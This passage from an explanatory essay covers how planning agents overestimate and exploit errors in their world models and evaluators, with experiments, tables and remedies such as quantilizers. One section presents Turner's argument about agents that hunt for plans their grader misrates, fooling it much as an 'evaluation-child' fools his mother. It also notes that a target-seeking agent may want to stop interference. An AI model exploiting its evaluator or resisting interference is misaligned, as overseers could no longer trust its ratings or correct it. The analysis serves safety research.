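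The exception is a "needle in a haystack" problem, where nearly all the actions are bad and one or two are excellent. With 25 such actions, an agent that focused on good ones tended to settle for the first decent option it found, while an agent that explored evenly eventually found the best. With 100 actions, exploring evenly took too long to have an advantage. Focusing on good actions also mattered less when the agent could examine many options at the moment of choice. In a typical setting with 25 actions, the differences disappeared once it could examine about ten.

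Each imagined trial gave these agents accurate information about the action, which real agents may not get. In *Learning to Plan from Actual and Counterfactual Experiences*, Yang and Gerstenberg asked people to plan paths across a desert where some tiles were quicksand 80% of the time. After each trip, some participants also drew the path they should have taken. The drawn paths crossed fewer unsafe tiles than the ones they had taken, but drawing them didn't help people learn which tiles were unsafe, so imagining a better action can use what someone already knows without adding to it.

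### Rats at a junction

Rats provide more direct evidence about which futures an animal represents. Their hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, contains *place cells*, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. If the cells for a distant spot fire, researchers can infer that the rat's brain is representing that spot. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* describes a study by Johnson and Redish in which rats paused at a difficult junction and looked from side to side. As they did, the place cells for one route fired in sequence, followed by those for the other.

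Goals seem to affect which places an agent simulates. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 neurons at once in each of four rats. The rats looked for chocolate in an arena with 36 wells, alternating between a random well and a "home" well that stayed the same all day. While a rat paused, bursts of activity lasting about a tenth of a second traced paths of up to two metres. When the rat was away from home, these paths ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. They also matched the route it took next better than the one it had just taken, even when it had never made that trip before.

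Other recordings show rats representing their options more evenly. *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (Kay, Chung and colleagues, 2019) found that as rats ran towards a fork, their place cells could alternate between representing the left and right arms eight times a second. This activity didn't reliably predict which way the rat would go.

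Rats represent bad destinations too. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which rats received mild shocks at one end of a track. Later, the rats stopped before the shock zone and turned back. Just before they turned, their place cells represented the path into it. People in the points game often stopped exploring when they reached a large loss, but these rats seem to have simulated the whole path to the bad outcome and turned back because of it.

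It is less clear how much the activity contributes to the choice. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, rats waiting in a start box mostly represented the correct destination, but also some others. Suppressing hippocampal activity before they set off led to more mistakes in rats trained to navigate by a map of the arena, but not in those trained to navigate relative to their own bodies. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* suggests such activity may represent possibilities in general, including ones the animal isn't planning to pursue.

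The recordings show that a rat's brain often represents the home well, but not how likely the rat thinks it is to reach it. A rat that often attends to the well may still accurately estimate its chances of getting there.

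## What goes wrong when an agent searches hard for the best-looking plan?

An agent can expect too much from the plan it chooses even if its forecasts aren't biased toward optimism, because it chooses the plan that looks best. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the chosen plan looks good because of an error in the world model or the outcome evaluator.

### The optimiser's curse

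Suppose an agent considers n plans that are all truly worth 0. Its estimate of each plan has a random error from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent. No single estimate is biased, but the agent picks the highest one. We can work out how high that estimate will be on average:

1. The chance that one estimate is below x is Φ(x), the share of the bell curve that lies below x.
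2. The highest estimate is below x only if all n estimates are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ.
3. The probability density of the highest estimate is the slope of that function, nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x.
4. The average of the highest estimate is therefore n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

| Plans compared | True value of each | Average estimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
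| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 3.85 |

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem, the *optimiser's curse*, in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for up to ten options. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov calculated the figure for 10,000 options in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (2014).

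The curse doesn't require a bell curve or equally good plans. Let A be the plan with the highest estimate and B the plan that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as B's does. Since B's estimate is right on average, A's is right or too high on average. *SAFER* (2026), which applies this result to planning for self-driving cars, adds that the average overestimate is at least as large as the average value the agent loses by not choosing B.

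The curse is weaker when some plans are clearly better than others. With three plans worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. With plans worth −3, 0 and 3, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the average overestimate is only 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrected a simulation error in the original paper. The original reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, so it made the overestimate seem to shrink faster than it does as the gaps between plans grow.

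An agent that picks the best-looking plan tends to overestimate that plan's value, but less so when the estimates share errors. Suppose two plans are each worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is +1 three quarters of the time, so the better-looking plan seems to be worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average is 0. A delivery robot that overestimates its battery charge will expect too much of every route, but this may not affect which route it takes.

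If all the errors are about the same size and the agent knows nothing else about the plans, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best guess, though it tends to turn out worse than estimated. The agent does worse when it understands some plans better than others. Suppose it correctly values one familiar plan at 1, and its estimates of ten unfamiliar plans, each truly worth 0, have errors with a standard deviation of 1. At least one unfamiliar plan will look better than the familiar one 82% of the time. With 100 unfamiliar plans, this is practically certain, so the agent would do better to consider fewer plans.

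A planner with a learned world model has much the same problem, because the model is usually accurate near its training data and less accurate elsewhere. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the problem arises with any search method that concentrates on actions that the model's errors make look better than they are.

### Bad predictions and bad judgements

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes two ways a dangerous plan can get a good score. In a *specification error*, the evaluator doesn't penalize the hazard. For example, the delivery robot may lose points for broken vases but not for scratched floors. In *cost underestimation*, the evaluator does penalize the hazard, but the model predicts too little of it, such as when it predicts that a vase will wobble and the vase would actually fall.

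Researchers can tell prediction errors from evaluator errors by carrying out the plan and applying the same evaluator to the real result. If the real result scores badly, the prediction was wrong, but if it scores well and the owner is still unhappy, the evaluator was wrong.

*Search or Scoring?* used this test on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. The planner scored each plan by the distance between its predicted outcome and a goal image. The same distance, measured from the real outcome, ranked a randomly chosen success ahead of a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. Measured from the predicted outcome, it did so only 54% of the time, barely above chance. The scoring method therefore worked on these tasks, but the predictions were too poor for it to reliably tell successes from failures.

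The same researchers then tested the arm without the model. They found the 30 recorded movements that best matched the arm's current and target positions, averaged them, and had the arm carry out the average. The arm solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks this way, compared with at most 87 when the model chose among the recordings.

However, a failed plan doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the search may never have found a good plan. For each of 20 failures on Push-T, the researchers scored a plan that they knew would work. In 17 cases, that plan scored better under the planner's own scoring than all 900 recorded candidates. Making the search four times larger improved real outcomes only in settings where most failures came from the search missing a better-scoring plan.

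### When more search makes plans worse

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured what happens to a plan as the search continues. The adversarial examples in the title are images that a program has adjusted until a classifier labels them with high confidence as, for example, a cat, although a person sees only coloured blocks. A planner adjusts actions in much the same way, until the model predicts success.

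Tian and colleagues ran their main tests with released world models and the cross-entropy method, using 300 candidate plans of 25 actions in each of 30 rounds. A planner normally carries out only its final plan, but they ran the current plan in the simulator after every round, always from the same starting position. They then compared the plan's *predicted cost* with its *true cost*, which uses the same formula for distance to the goal but measures from the frame the simulator reached. Any gap between the two therefore comes from the world model.

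In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a goal in another room. With the world model DINO-WM, the plan's success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after 30. When the search ran for 60 rounds, the rate fell to 0.28. The predicted outcomes kept improving throughout, while the actual outcomes got worse after round 11. During the 30 rounds, the search found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems, but by the end it had replaced 64 of these with plans that failed.

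Success fell less on two tasks with LeWorldModel, from 0.68 to 0.64 at moving a cube with a robot arm and from 0.80 to 0.77 in TwoRoom, another task with a doorway.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that gives more weight to plans with lower predicted costs instead of keeping a fixed number of elites. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. So hard search often produces adversarial plans, but some models are accurate enough on some tasks that hard search does little damage.

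The planner couldn't reliably detect these failures from the model's predictions. For problems that an earlier plan had solved, Tian and colleagues tried to predict which later plans would fail. On their scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Checks for unusual predicted states scored at most 0.63. The search had selected plans whose predicted endings looked like success, so those predicted endings resembled ordinary training data even when the plans failed.

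Extreme actions were a slightly better clue on Wall, where limiting actions to the range in the training data raised success from 0.39 to 0.52. The same limit lowered success on the other two tasks. On the cube task, only 3% of actions were outside that range even without the limit. The adversarial plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a fault in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on test data was normal, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the fault. The planner then found plans with oversized actions that exploited the mismatch. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 0.82.

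*Search or Scoring?* also tested Wall and attributed 19 of 25 failures to the search missing a good plan. The two findings are compatible because a search can replace a working plan with one that the model scores too highly, and still miss a third plan that works and would have scored even higher.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, tested a planner on 16 Push-T cases, giving it 4, 8 or 12 updates to improve one decision. It succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases, respectively. The two cases lost with more updates came from the same scene, so this is weak evidence that extra planning does harm.

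*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) checked whether a planner that follows the model's slopes exploits the model's errors more than planners that sample at random. With the shortest horizon, every planner predicted about 2 points more than it received. We would expect roughly this gap from value estimates that the designers had trained to be optimistic. If the estimates are equally optimistic about every plan, their optimism doesn't change which plan is chosen.

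### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also found a way to catch many of these plans. They trained a small second network to do the reverse of a world model, which is to look at two states and work out what actions came between them. It learned from real transitions in the training data. The check then works like this:

1. The world model predicts the states that a candidate plan would pass through.
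2. The second network looks at each pair of neighbouring predicted states and estimates the actions between them.
3. The planner compares these estimates with the actions in the plan.
4. It adds a penalty for any mismatch and ranks the plans by the total.

Suppose a plan's pushes add up to 12 cm, but the two predicted states look only 6 cm of pushing apart. Either the push or the predicted result must be wrong, so the plan gets a penalty.

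The world models in these tests predict one state for every block of five actions. Moving 2 cm and then 1 cm leads to the same place as moving 1 cm and then 2 cm, so the network can't recover the individual actions from the two states. It estimates their sum instead. The penalty and the new cost are

r = average over blocks of (estimated sum − planned sum)²

new cost = predicted cost + λr,

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 2 and a mismatch of 4, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 5 and a mismatch of 1. With λ = 2, their new costs are 10 and 7, so the planner prefers the working plan. The check doesn't have to identify bad plans with certainty. It only has to penalise them by more than the model's mistaken preference for them.

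With the check, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.76, and the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52% to 10%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main tests.

| World model and task | Planner | Solved, then lost | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
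| LeWorldModel, two-jointed arm | Cross-entropy | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWorldModel, cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWorldModel, cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | Cross-entropy | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
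| JEPA-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The check helped most where the planner lost the most problems. It brought no significant gain where the planner lost few, and success there often fell. It also helped little on the two-jointed arm, where the effects of actions don't simply add up. Tian and colleagues recommend using about 50 trial problems to measure how many a planner loses before deciding whether to use the check.

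These results are for a single search with no replanning. With replanning, the check raised success on the cube task from 0.70 to 0.81. It made almost no difference on Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds and lets the agent try again.

### When the agent wants a high rating

The round-trip check can't find errors in the evaluator. If a plan would scratch the floor and the model predicts the scratches perfectly, the actions and states will match. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a common way of designing agents makes errors in the evaluator especially dangerous.

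In this design, one part of the AI proposes plans and another part, which Turner calls a grader, rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, so they build the grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce and train the agent to find the plans with the highest ratings. On Turner's account, the agent then cares about ratings, not diamonds. If some strange plan would get an enormous rating without producing any diamonds, the agent would try to find that plan.

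Turner illustrates this with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She can choose what he will care about:

- **Evaluation-child** cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be working hard and behaving well.
- **Value-child** cares about working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child has a reason to look for behaviour that would fool his mother. He chooses plans by consulting his mental model of her, so he doesn't have to deceive her in person. If the model gives an absurd plan the highest rating, that plan is a success by his standards. This differs from tampering with a reward or a camera, because the agent leaves the evaluator intact and finds an input that the evaluator misjudges.

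Value-child also plans. In Turner's story, he meets his friends before school and they start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will still be thinking about it in his maths class, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He makes predictions and judges them, but he isn't trying to find the plan he would rate highest. Turner's objection applies to someone whose only aim in life is to find the plan they would rate as most enjoyable, but not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with their brother and picks the most enjoyable one.

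Turner thought a better evaluator was unlikely to solve the problem, because one mistakenly high rating among the huge number of possible plans can be enough to make the agent choose a bad plan. He was about 95% confident that developers wouldn't train an evaluator that is secure against an agent as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was moderately smarter than the agent. He accepted that the problem is mild when the agent has few actions to choose from, or when the designers list the plans they will allow.

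### Replies to Turner

One reply is that any way of making an AI choose good plans has to select strongly for something, and may select for the wrong thing. The mother might raise an "almost-value-child" who values difficult work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Developers might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for a plan that made the pictures. The AI would then value pictures and pursue them as hard as Turner's agent pursues ratings. Another critic adds that giving the AI its own values only hides the conflict, because the AI would see what the programmer considers a loophole as a clever way to make lots of diamonds.

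Critics also argue that planning is too useful to give up. If agents that search for high-scoring plans outperform other agents, somebody will build them, and safety researchers need to know how to make them safe. Turner answered that he doesn't oppose planning. He thinks searching all possible plans is wasteful because the agent then has to keep its own search from exploiting errors in its evaluator. He added that people usually consider only two or three plans. But the process that generates those few plans has already done most of the selecting, and it can have errors too.

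Critics also objected that good values don't prevent mistakes. Value-child might read about brain surgery, conclude that an operation would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to perform it. Turner agreed that this could happen but said value-child doesn't seek out such errors and would want to avoid them. His critics replied that people often fall for cults and strange ideologies without wanting to be wrong. A very capable AI would consider many more ideas than a person, so it would have more chances to come across a harmful one that appeals to it.

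The experiments support the critics on this point. The cross-entropy method replaced 64 working plans on Wall with failing ones simply by searching for high-scoring plans. An agent needs only an imperfect model and a long search to find adversarial plans, so giving it good values wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

But I think Turner is right that motives affect what an agent does when it suspects an error. Suppose an evaluator gives one plan 12 points and another 8, but the agent has separate evidence that the 12 is 90% likely to be a mistake and that the plan would then produce nothing. An agent that wants diamonds values the first plan at 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and chooses the second. An agent that wants high ratings chooses the first, and it has no reason to look for such evidence. This difference should matter more as agents get better at reasoning about their own evaluators. However, wanting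 diamonds instead of ratings helps only if the agent can find its evaluator's errors, and nobody in this debate showed how to give an AI the right values reliably.

### Remedies and what they assume

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on Wall, using the cross-entropy method and no replanning:

| Change to the planner or model | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Twice as many rounds | 0.28 |
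| Three times as many candidates | 0.45 |
| Actions limited to the training range | 0.52 |
| Search stopped early | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five models | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| Model retrained on corrected data | 0.82 |

**Uncertainty penalties** lower a plan's score when the agent is unsure how good the plan is. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version, in which the agent combines each estimate with what it believed about such plans beforehand. Suppose the true values of such plans have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One plan is estimated at 3, with a typical error of 0.5, and another at 4, with a typical error of 2. The agent should multiply the first estimate by 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 and the second by 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2. This gives 2.4 and 0.8, so the plan with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

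This removes the curse completely if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where they come from. The agent has to know how large its errors are for each kind of plan, and on Wall, the model's predictions looked just as normal when they were wrong as when they were right.

**Model ensembles** estimate uncertainty by comparing several models, assuming they make different mistakes. If five models had independent errors, averaging them would cut the typical error by a factor of √5, and the best of 10,000 worthless plans would seem to be worth about 1.7 instead of 3.85. If all five made the same error, averaging wouldn't reduce it. This may be why the ensemble did only moderately well on Wall, since models that learn from the same faulty positions are likely to share the fault. But even similar models can help. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that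 choosing plans with several saved versions of a model worked better than using the same amount of computation on one version.

**Stopping early** assumes that the search tends to find good plans before bad ones and that somebody knows when to stop. The best stopping point depends on the task. Tian and colleagues chose it using separate practice problems, which raised success on the cube task from 0.64 to 0.68 but made no difference in TwoRoom. Stopping early also misses any good plans that only a longer search would find.

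**Quantilizers** limit how far an agent's choices can depart from ordinary behaviour. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would work like this:

1. Take a *base distribution* of plans that are normally safe, such as the trades that human traders make.
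2. Rank the plans by the evaluator's score.
3. Choose a fraction q, such as the top 10%.
4. Pick a plan at random from that top fraction, in proportion to how common each plan is in the base distribution.

No plan can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Suppose one human trading plan in 10,000 would cause a crash, and the evaluator doesn't count crashes as bad. With q = 0.1, the chance of choosing such a plan is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the evaluator gives all of them the highest score, whereas an agent that maximised the score could choose one every time.

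A smaller q gives higher scores but allows more risk. If the scores in the base distribution form a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the top 1% average 2.67. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% therefore raises the average score by 0.9 standard deviations, but makes the limit on the risk ten times looser. According to *When to use quantilization*, no method can achieve a higher expected score under the same limit on how much more likely any plan becomes than it was in the base distribution.

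The guarantee depends on the base distribution, so if ordinary traders often cause crashes, the quantilizer may too. Quantilizing also assumes that ordinary behaviour includes plans good enough for the job, which may not be true if people can't do the job. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps can make a whole sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the limit has to apply to complete plans, which are much harder to sample.

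**Aspiration-based agents** try to hit a target instead of getting as much as possible. Suppose a household wants its robot to bring home 2.5 apples on average. The robot can stay at home and get none, or walk to the market and buy three or six. It can meet the target by walking to the market with probability 5/6 and buying three apples there, since 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. For longer tasks, the method is:

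1. Work out the lowest and highest expected totals that the agent can reach after each action.
2. Give each action its own target, as close as possible to the current one but within that action's range.
3. Pick one action whose target is at or below the current target, and one whose target is at or above it.
4. Choose between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
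5. See what happens, adjust the target to what is now possible, and repeat.

If the world model is correct and the target is achievable, this provably gives the right total on average. Designers can also use a target range, such as 19 to 23 apples, which leaves the agent more ways to succeed.

A target limits the optimiser's curse but doesn't remove it. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people also overestimate an option when they choose it because its estimate passes a positive threshold. Suppose again that all plans are worth 0 and the estimates have errors with standard deviation 1, but the agent now picks at random among plans with estimates between 1 and 2. On average, it overestimates its choice by about 1.4. This average stays the same whether it considers 100 plans or 10,000, whereas an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate overestimates by more as it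 considers more plans.

A plan can also meet its target in an unsafe way. An AI that had to restore the pre-industrial average global temperature could do so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. An agent that wants a fixed number of apples may still have a reason to stop anyone from interfering with them.

Supporters of these designs therefore want the agent to choose a safe plan from the many that meet the target, for example one that changes little else in the world. But the agent has to predict each plan's side effects. If it searches for the plan with the smallest predicted side effects, it will tend to find one whose side effects its model underestimates.

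## Do capable AI systems simulate outcomes, and does it improve their choices?

The planners described so far simulate outcomes because engineers built them to. A language model that works as an agent usually has no separate world model or planner. It reads the task and the record of what has happened, then writes its next action. It may still predict what the action will do, inside its network or in its written reasoning, and engineers can prompt it to write a prediction before it acts.

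Three questions about a capable AI system are easy to confuse: whether it contains enough information to simulate the world, whether it does simulate, and whether simulating improves its choices. A library of chess books contains plenty of information about chess but doesn't simulate games, and a person can imagine the result of every move and still play badly.

### The world model inside a policy

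*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about agents that can pursue many different goals. An outsider can work out the transition probabilities of such an agent's environment from the actions it takes for different goals, without looking inside the agent. This is close to the opposite of what the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991, that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

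The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, any of which will do. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
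- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, the agent does at least 80% as well as an ideal agent.

The proof relies on goals that offer a choice. Suppose we want to find out how often the short route breaks the vase, and the owner replaces the vase after each accident. We ask the delivery robot to take the short route 100 times and either break the vase at most r times or break it more than r times. Each option requires a different first move, so the robot's first move shows which option it is pursuing.

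If r is 3, a competent robot chooses more than 3 breakages, and if r is 20, it chooses at most 20, so it switches somewhere in between. When the true chance of breakage is 10%, the probability of at most 9 breakages is 45%, and of at most 10 is 58%. An ideal robot therefore switches at r = 10, which gives the correct estimate of 10 out of 100. A robot with δ = 0.2 might choose the worse option at r = 9, where the odds are close, but not at 8 or 10, so its choices would give an estimate of 9% or 10%.

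In general, if P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.1, n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 4.7 percentage points. The same limit holds for an agent that does only a tenth as well as an ideal one, if it can handle goals of depth 801.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the estimate could be off by 0.5 percentage points, which is five times the true chance. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having a useful estimate of how likely a rare disaster is. The theorem also doesn't cover permanent damage, because it assumes the agent can return to any earlier state.

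Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The method still estimated the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

This does not apply to agents that have only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that, even if such an agent is ideal, its choices can't be used to infer any limits on the transition probabilities. To reach the hall in one step, for example, a robot only has to know which action is most likely to get it there, and it takes that action whether the chance is 90% or 9%.

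*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin between the two options every time and still do at least half as well as an ideal agent, but nothing could be learned from its choices. With 100 trials, a true chance of 10% and δ = 0.2, the error under the new bound is at most 5.9 percentage points.

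The extension also covers agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can act at random until it happens to complete all the trials, so it needs to know the probabilities only for that first move. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalised for taking longer, and that agents whose goals concern only their observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

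Richens, Abel and colleagues summarize their results in *General agents need world models* by concluding that there is "no model-free path to AGI". This claim is about what an agent must learn, and they say explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan. A huge table listing an action for every goal and history could meet the theorem's conditions without simulating anything.

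### Signs of learned look-ahead

Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it simulates outcomes. They often train a *probe*, a small model that predicts some fact, such as the position of a piece on a board, from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, so researchers also change the activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

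Thomas Bush and others (2025), cited by Richens and colleagues, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Although nobody had given the network a world model or a search procedure, the researchers could use probes to read from its internal activity the routes along which it would later push the boxes. By changing that activity, they could make it follow a different route.

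Erik Jenner and others (2024) found similar evidence in the chess network Leela when it chose moves without tree search. In puzzles with one clearly best line of play, the network's activity on the squares of later moves had an unusually strong effect on its choice of first move. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, it represented words that could end the second line before it began writing that line. When the researchers swapped in another word, the model often wrote a line that led up to the new one.

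These experiments are good evidence that some networks represent future steps and that those representations affect what the networks do next. It is harder to show that a network compares several futures and rejects the bad ones. The poetry example also differs from testing an action in advance, because the model controls the whole line and doesn't have to predict how anything else will respond.

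Language models also make predictions in their written reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that had to set up a mailing list on a mail server. The server kept rejecting the list's address. The model predicted that a new delivery route would be enough, tried variations on this and ran out of time. After extra training in predicting how computer systems respond, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the route. The model then added the address to the server's list of known recipients, which worked.

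Before this training, 69.9% of the model's written predictions in a set of such tasks matched what happened, and afterward 78.3% did. So the model was already making mostly correct predictions before the training. These figures cover only the turns in which the model wrote a prediction, so they don't measure how often it writes one. The written predictions also may not be what drives its choices.

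### Language models as their own simulators

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews *text world models*, which describe the predicted state in words. Engineers can train a language model to do this, prompt an ordinary one, or have one write a simulation program. In *self-simulation*, a language model predicts the results of its own next action.

WebDreamer, which Yu Gu and others developed for browsing websites, is the best-known example. It runs the usual loop of proposing, predicting, scoring and acting, but uses one language model for every step. Before clicking a link, for instance, the model describes what the website would show next and rates how much that would help with the task.

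Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, report that WebDreamer raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 26.0% to 37.0% on a set of web tasks. They argue that this gain doesn't show the predictions helped, because removing the simulation also removes text about each action, which might be useful even if its prediction is wrong. They cite another web agent that could do worse when prompted to simulate than when planning without simulation, although it chose much better when shown the true outcomes.

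Longer simulations are harder. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B on browser and desktop tasks. Given a screen and an action, the models picked the true next screen out of two in 77% to 86% of cases, where guessing would get 50%. But when they wrote out a whole procedure, only 50% to 65% of their plans matched the correct one. With a relevant tutorial, 85% to 95% matched. Many of the errors therefore came from not knowing how a particular program works, which a model can't fix by thinking for longer.

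### Models with an exact simulator

A perfect simulator would eliminate bad predictions, but not other causes of bad choices. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models something close to a perfect simulator. At each step, the agent could act for real or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

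The researchers also gave the models questions about pictures. Here the simulator was Wan2.1, a video-generating model that is much less reliable.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Used exact copy | Used video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% | 0% |
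| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% | 37% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% | 1.2% |

The success rates are averages over the four tasks with the exact copy, and the last two columns give the share of cases in which the model used the simulator at least once. Five models used the video model in under 1% of cases. That may have been sensible, because it barely changed their accuracy on the picture questions. They used the exact copy more often, but six of the nine models did worse with access to it, and the largest gain in average success rate was two percentage points. GPT-5 improved on two of the four tasks, from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban.

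Qian and colleagues found that agents often simulated repeatedly without making progress. They also tended to simulate one idea to confirm it instead of comparing several. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though this could be because they simulated more when they were already struggling. Requiring them to simulate before acting lowered performance further.

Part of the loss may come from how the test counts steps. Qian and colleagues describe a procedure in which simulated and real actions count towards the same limit, so an agent that simulates has fewer steps left for real actions. But the shared limit can't explain why agents misread simulations or kept repeating them.

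### Placebo tests of self-simulation

Chen and Chen removed the decision about when to simulate. Like WebDreamer, their planner considers every candidate action and takes the one with the highest rating. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds household objects, heats or cleans them, and puts them somewhere else. A separate planning program, given the location of everything in the game, computed the best action, so they could grade every choice exactly.

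Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions with four possible actions each. In each decision, one action was impossible at that moment, such as taking a cup from a table in another room. A language model read a short note about each action and rated the action from 1 to 9. Chen and Chen changed only the notes. Some notes were placebos that looked like simulations but lacked the part that was supposed to help.

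| Note about each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% correct | 85.3% correct | 85.3% correct |
| True outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True outcome, but not which objects come into view | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Model's own simulation | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Purpose of the action, with no prediction | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
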